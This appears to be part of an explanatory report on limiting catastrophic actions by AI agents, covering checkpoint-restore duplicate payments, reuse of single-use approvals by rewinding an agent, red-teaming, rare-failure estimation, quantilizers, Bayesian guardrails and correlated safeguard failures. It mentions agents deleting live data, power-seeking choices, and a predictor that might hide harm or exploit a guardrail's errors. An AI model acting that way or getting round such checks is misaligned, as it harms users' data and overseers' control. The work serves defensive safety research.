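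A safer way to undo a database change is to reverse it only if the value is still the one the agent wrote. In the tests, this corrected the row the agent had changed and kept a colleague's edits to other rows. If the colleague had since edited the same row, the undo left it alone. Waghmare and Sufi chose their cases to expose particular weaknesses, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also didn't test edits made at the same moment as the undo, which could be harder to handle.

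These results are a reason to find mistakes quickly. Restoring a snapshot a minute after a bad edit may lose no other work, but restoring it a week later could erase a week of a whole team's work.

### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Many programs for building and running agents can save a copy of the agent's state, called a checkpoint, and return to it after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can cause new harm. In the paper's example, an agent sends Bob $500 under a random reference number. A faulty reply from another service then crashes the agent, and the software restores it to a checkpoint from before the payment. The agent now has no record of paying, so it pays again.

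Banks can guard against duplicate payments by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. After a restore, an ordinary program would normally repeat the same request, but a language model generates a new one with a new number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment and Bob receives $1,000. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored runs paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

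Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back an approval the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent single-use permission to delete one customer's data. After the deletion, an employee rewinds the agent to when it still held the permission and tells it to delete another customer's data. In a simulation, this worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the permission was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used permissions. A second approver's consent should therefore name the exact target, and the server should record when the agent has used it.

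Zheng and colleagues found reports of related problems in all 12 agent programs they surveyed. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same meaning as a logged one, the agent would get the old reply and the action would not run again. If it differed, for instance in the recipient, someone would have to confirm explicitly that this was a new course of action. They had not built this system, and the comparing model could make mistakes. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) extends the idea with a machine-checked definition of how restoring should work, measurements of five agent frameworks and a working repair.

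An agent can repeat an action even without a restore. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated a lost confirmation, in which a service carries out a request but its reply never arrives. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but when a confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. With simple retrying, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

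Sah and colleagues then had a program compute a key from the task and the details of the call and attach it to each request, so that a service could recognise a repeat. This prevented every duplicate at the three services that supported such keys. Duplicates still occurred in 45.4% of all trials, because half of the 12 tasks used services with no protection against them. A computed key should also prevent the second payment to Bob, as long as the restored agent repeats the same details. Where a service doesn't support keys, the agent can check whether the first request succeeded before it tries again.

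### Actions that nobody can undo

A system can't undo an injury, take back a message someone has read or a secret a stranger has copied, or reverse a payment that has settled. Mistakes like these have to be caught before they take effect. For example, an email program can hold each message for ten minutes, and a company can send payments in one daily batch. These delays prevent harm only if someone checks what is waiting.

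In staging, the agent prepares an action and someone else carries it out. The agent might write a draft, publish a web page to a private preview or queue payments. An accountant who reviews 50 queued payments together may notice that two pay the same invoice, which would be hard to spot from separate approval requests.

A dry run, or rehearsal, shows what a command would do without doing it. If a user asks an agent to remove a small test folder and the dry run lists 40,000 files, the mistake is obvious. But a dry run can't show whether the user wants those files, and the system may change before the real command runs. Rehearsing physical actions requires a simulation, which helps only if it includes the situation that goes wrong. The Cruise taxi's software misread an unusual collision, so simulating ordinary crashes might not have revealed the fault.

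### What the protection costs

Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Narrow credentials require similar work, because an agent that moves to a new task may need a new token.

STRATUS was also slower, averaging 812 seconds per fault compared with 223 seconds for the next most successful agent, which repaired 6 of the 13. Its guarantee depends on only one agent making changes at a time, which would slow down a company that runs many. Delayed deletion adds storage costs and can conflict with a customer's request to erase personal data promptly.

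The limits themselves need testing. Dhuri wrote in the notes on three separate days that the test script matched the plan, and found only on 12 November, more than two weeks after the experiment, that the gate had been on when it should have been off. A company could make the opposite mistake, leaving the gate off, and not find out until an agent deleted something. It should therefore regularly send a forbidden but harmless request and confirm that the gate refuses it.

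## How small can the chance of a catastrophic action be shown to be?

Ordinary testing can seldom show that an agent's chance of a catastrophic action is below one in a million, because testers would need about three million runs without a failure. Other methods can support lower estimates, but each depends on an assumption that is hard to test. In the examples here, a catastrophe is a company losing the only copy of its production data, though some of the researchers have far larger harms in mind.

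### What a clean test record proves

If an agent fails in a share *p* of its runs, the chance that *n* independent runs all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million tasks |
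|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks produced no flags of the highest severity. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of such flags is below about 1 in 18,000, which could still mean up to 55 a day at a million tasks a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million would take three million runs without a flag, costing $3 million at a dollar each, and the developer would have to start again after any change to the model that might affect its behaviour.

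The rule also holds only if the testers recognise every failure and the runs are independent. Running the same 100 tasks 100 times doesn't count as 10,000 independent tests, because a dangerous situation missing from the 100 tasks will never come up. Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that a change in a model's inputs can make catastrophic failures much more common, even if nobody intends it. An agent with three million clean runs on tidy test projects may do much worse at a company where staging and production share a token.

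### Searching for failures

Testers can search for dangerous situations rather than only wait for them to come up. In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a training scheme in which a judge can decide whether any record of an agent's behaviour is catastrophic. The judge is too slow to check actions in real use, but during training it can examine invented situations as well as real ones. It should mark a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation the agent could reasonably be expected to handle.

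Ideally, the developer would search every possible environment, penalise the agent for each catastrophe, and repeat until none remained. That would take far too long, so Christiano replaced the full search with a red team, here a second model that plays the part of the environment and tries to cause a catastrophe:

1. The agent and the red team take turns, which produces a record.
2. If the judge finds a catastrophe, the agent gets a reward of −1, the red team gets +1, and the count of safe games returns to zero.
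3. If the judge finds none, the red team gets −1 and the count goes up by one.
4. When the count reaches a chosen number, the agent moves on to a real task.

To prevent a loss like the one at PocketOS, the red team might build an imitation staging environment and leave a production token in an unrelated file. If 1,000 such attempts all fail to cause a catastrophic action, the red team's chance of success on each attempt is probably below about 0.3%. This is more reassuring than 1,000 ordinary runs because the red team chose situations it thought were dangerous, but a better red team might still succeed. Christiano thought the approach had serious problems and could not work alone.

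Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried a simple version with people as the red team. Their harmless stand-in for a catastrophe was a sentence in which a story character was injured. One language model continued stories a sentence at a time, and a second model, the classifier, rejected continuations it judged to describe an injury. Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and another model paraphrased them to produce more. The contractors then used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier on the failures from each round.

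After this training, the time contractors needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The failures they found also tended to be less blatant. But the researchers could still find more serious ones, partly because they used different tricks.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. Of 2,447 injurious continuations in the ordinary test set, the classifier missed two before the training and two after it. With so few misses, the true miss rate could be from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes.

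The low miss rate came mainly from a very strict threshold. The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, which did little damage because the first model could write another. An action gate that blocked a quarter of an agent's harmless commands would be much more disruptive.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

Several later methods estimate how often a model fails without waiting for failures to occur at their natural rate. In importance sampling, testers run a proposal model that fails more often than the real one, then correct for the difference. Suppose the real agent deletes live data once in a million runs, and the proposal model is 1,000 times as likely to produce each of the dangerous runs. In 100,000 runs, the real agent would probably never delete live data, but the proposal model would do so about 100 times. Testers count each deletion as a thousandth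 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.1 failures in 100,000 runs, or one in a million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often a particular request leads to a harmful answer. The proposal model must be able to produce every kind of failure the real model can. A proposal model that ignores users' instructions might produce many unauthorised deletions but few mistakes about which folder a name refers to. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes combining several proposal distributions, which could reduce this problem.

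Another approach divides a rare event into more common stages. If a failure requires a run to pass six stages, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the probability of failure is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Testers can estimate each of the six probabilities from a few hundred runs that start at that stage. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* multiplies probabilities in this way to estimate probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

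The hard part is recognising which unfinished runs are getting closer to a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a model trained to recognise them would need examples of the failure, which ordinary runs almost never provide. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training by using signals inside the language model to choose which unfinished texts to sample more. Its estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from direct sampling. For an agent with tools, testers would also have to simulate the services it uses, and an unrealistic simulation could make a precise estimate wrong.

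The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding an example of one. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. The researchers describe the likely inputs with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve, and calculate how each layer changes it. At the end of the network they add a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and calculate the probability that it outputs 1.

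In the Center's example, the detector raises an alarm only if 20 internal signals are all unusually large. If each is large 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability of an alarm is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling could not measure a probability that small, but the calculation is only valid if the signals are independent. If a shared cause made all 20 large at the same times, the probability would be 1%. The Center's methods had not yet done better than importance sampling, and it did not know how to build a good enough detector.

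The Center is mainly concerned with AI systems that deliberately cause large-scale harm. It argues that rough estimates would be enough to expose them, since catastrophic actions are too complex for a system to take by accident. This is reasonable for building a doomsday device, but deleting a database takes only one short command, so the estimate would have to be accurate for accidents of that kind.

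### Forecasting from the riskiest tests

Some requests are much more likely than others to cause a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This probability may be 1 in 10,000 even if the model has answered the request safely every time so far.

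They then look at how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of requests. If *p* is the probability that only one request in *n* exceeds, they find that

−log(−log *p*)

rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*. They fit the line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it. In practice, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent of *p* by about the same factor. The first two rows below are invented test results, and the last two are the forecast.

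| Number of requests | Chance of failure on the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁷ (about 1 in 460) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁸ (about 1 in 60) |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test requests once would probably see no failures, but the forecast would show the risk growing quickly.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests. Jones and colleagues' method also forecast fairly accurately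 how often models would choose power-seeking and similar options in multiple-choice questions, though a model may act differently when it has real tools.

A developer could use the same idea to look for dangerous commands. At a given point in a run, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the developer can calculate the chance that it will write `rm -rf "$HOME"` without waiting for it to happen. But many other commands would do the same damage, and covering them all would require repeated sampling, which takes much more computation.

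Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of requests they had tested. They expect the method to work for larger numbers, but they did not study what happens when the kinds of requests change.

### Choosing among trusted actions

A designer can also limit the risk by restricting how the agent chooses actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed there. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what careful people do in the same situation. It ranks the actions by how well they should do the task, keeps the best fraction *q* (the best 1% if *q* = 0.01), and picks one of those at random.

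Let *D*(*a*) be the chance that the trusted distribution produces action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the chance that the quantilizer does. The actions it keeps have a total probability of *q* under *D*, so their probabilities must be divided by *q* to add up to 1. The quantilizer never chooses the others. For every action, therefore,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

If the catastrophic actions have a total probability of ε under *D*, adding up this inequality over all of them gives

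chance of a catastrophe ≤ ε/*q*.

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and *q* = 0.01, the limit is 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000. For example, suppose one action in a million typical actions is catastrophic. The best 1% contains 10,000 actions, so if the catastrophic action is among them, the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. An agent that always took the highest-ranked action would pick the catastrophic action if it ranked first.

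The limit covers a single decision, so the total risk grows as the agent makes more of them. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with flawed scoring rules. Quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard than agents trained to maximise the flawed score. But they clearly beat simple imitation of people in only one task and did somewhat worse in the other two. The quantilizers also learned from a limited number of recorded examples, so they only approximated the distribution that the proof requires.

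The proof also provides no way to estimate ε. If a company has 10,000 records of its engineers' actions and none is catastrophic, the 3/*n* rule shows only that ε is below 0.03%. With *q* = 0.01, the limit on the quantilizer's chance of a catastrophic action is then 3%, which is too high to protect a database. To lower that limit to one in a million, the company would need ε = 10⁻⁸, and showing that would take about 300 million records with no catastrophic action.

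### Assuming the worst plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that considers several theories of how the world works and updates their probabilities using Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Before an action, the guardrail estimates the probability of harm under each plausible theory and blocks the action if the highest estimate is above a threshold. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent chose its own plans in a similar way, but the guardrail can check actions proposed by any agent.

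For a storage volume, the theories might be:

| Theory about the volume | Probability after the evidence | Chance that deleting it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| It is an unused test copy | 90% | 0.1% |
| It is shared with the live service | 9% | 60% |
| It holds the only copy of customers' records | 1% | 99% |

Averaged over all three theories, the chance of harm is about 6.5%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the deletion. The cautious guardrail instead uses the highest estimate from any plausible theory. A theory is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all more likely ones. At α = 0.05, the first two theories qualify, so the estimate is 60% and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

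Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true chance of harm, provided that

α < δ × (the initial probability of the true theory).

The guardrail must therefore start with some probability on the true theory. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the designer wants to be 99% sure of the result, α has to be below 0.00001. Almost any theory with even slight support could then block an action.

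The researchers saw this problem in a simulated game with ten slot-machine arms, where a payout above a set limit caused an explosion and ended the game. With a very small α, the guardrail prevented nearly all explosions but also blocked almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it allowed many dangerous actions. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories.

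Bengio and colleagues list several obstacles to practical use. Nobody can yet calculate the probabilities efficiently for realistic theories, or turn a description such as "don't lose important data" into something a program can reliably predict. If a neural network estimates the harm instead, the agent might learn to exploit its errors.

Later work addresses the risk that the predictor itself might develop goals and hide harm. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training a predictor only to explain a fixed set of data, with no reward for the effects of its answers. Under their assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a predictor whose errors combine to allow serious harm. They exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so the proof doesn't cover a predictor that has no evidence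 that a volume is live.

No guardrail can enforce every possible rule perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to write any text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which is which. Some narrow rules meet this condition, such as a ban on one exact command, but a ban on any program that would ever delete a customer's file does not, because no algorithm can predict what every possible program will do.

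Quantilizers need a trusted distribution of actions, and the Bayesian guardrail needs a trustworthy account of harm. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that partly avoids these requirements by combining several models without knowing which are safe. The method takes a candidate answer from a randomly chosen model and is less likely to accept it if the other models would rarely produce it. After *R* rejections, it gives no answer. If at least *s* of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average chance for the safest *s* models.

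Suppose two of three models would each write a destructive command one time in a million, and the third would write it half the time. With *s* = 2 and *R* = 10, the combined risk is at most 1 in 100,000. But even safe models may agree so rarely that the method produces few answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a modified version of the method and describes the original's control over risk as partial. If all three models mistake a volume called "test-data" for a test copy, they will agree to delete it.

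### Multiplying the layers

Since no single safeguard can guarantee a very low risk, companies combine several. A rough calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in 0.063% of tasks, an action gate misses 11% of those, and 10% of the actions that get through cause damage nobody can repair:

0.00063 × 0.11 × 0.10 ≈ 0.000007

| Stage | Number per million tasks |
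|---|---|
| Agent attempts a dangerous action | 630 |
| Action passes the gate | 69 |
| Damage is permanent | 7 |

The 0.063% is the rate of serious flags of every kind in OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, the 11% is auto mode's miss rate on Anthropic's planted commands, and the 10% is invented, so together they don't describe any real system. Even if all three were right, a service that handled a million tasks a day would cause about 2,500 permanent losses a year.

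### When safeguards fail together

The multiplication is correct only if each percentage describes the actions that got past the previous stage. A company might instead test its backups separately and find that it can't repair the damage from 10% of all dangerous actions, or 63 per million tasks. If those 63 are as likely as the others to get past the gate, there are still about seven permanent losses per million tasks. But there could be anywhere from none, if the gate stops all 63, to 63, if it misses them all. The upper figure is nine times the original estimate, although neither safeguard's own failure rate has changed.

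In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the safeguards always fail in the same cases, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

Researchers compared seven methods for making AI systems safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three methods that fit easily into current training, including training on human feedback, shared almost all their weaknesses. All but one of the seven depended on the model's training carrying over safely to new situations. These findings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they concern ways to train and design AI systems rather than gates or backups. Their advice still applies to gates and backups, though. A less reliable safeguard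 can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails for different reasons than the other safeguards in use.

Two automated checkers could both fail because of misleading names. Suppose 10% of dangerous commands have a target with a misleading name, and both checkers miss all of these but only about 1% of the rest. Each checker tested separately would miss about 11% of dangerous commands. About 10% would get past both, far more than the 1.2% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates. Adding the second checker would hardly reduce the seven losses per million tasks.

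A backup that the agent's credentials can't delete would probably help more, because it would survive even if a misleading name fooled both the agent and the checker.

A company can measure shared failures by testing its safeguards in sequence. It could collect 300 dangerous commands that its gate had let through, run them on a realistic copy of its systems, and try to repair the damage each time. If it succeeded in all 300 cases, the 3/*n* rule would put the share of such commands that cause permanent loss below 1%. With the other two figures unchanged, that would mean fewer than one permanent loss per million tasks. Showing the same thing with ordinary tasks would take more than four million tasks without a permanent loss. The result would hold only if the 300 commands resembled the ones the gate misses in real use, including those with misleading names.
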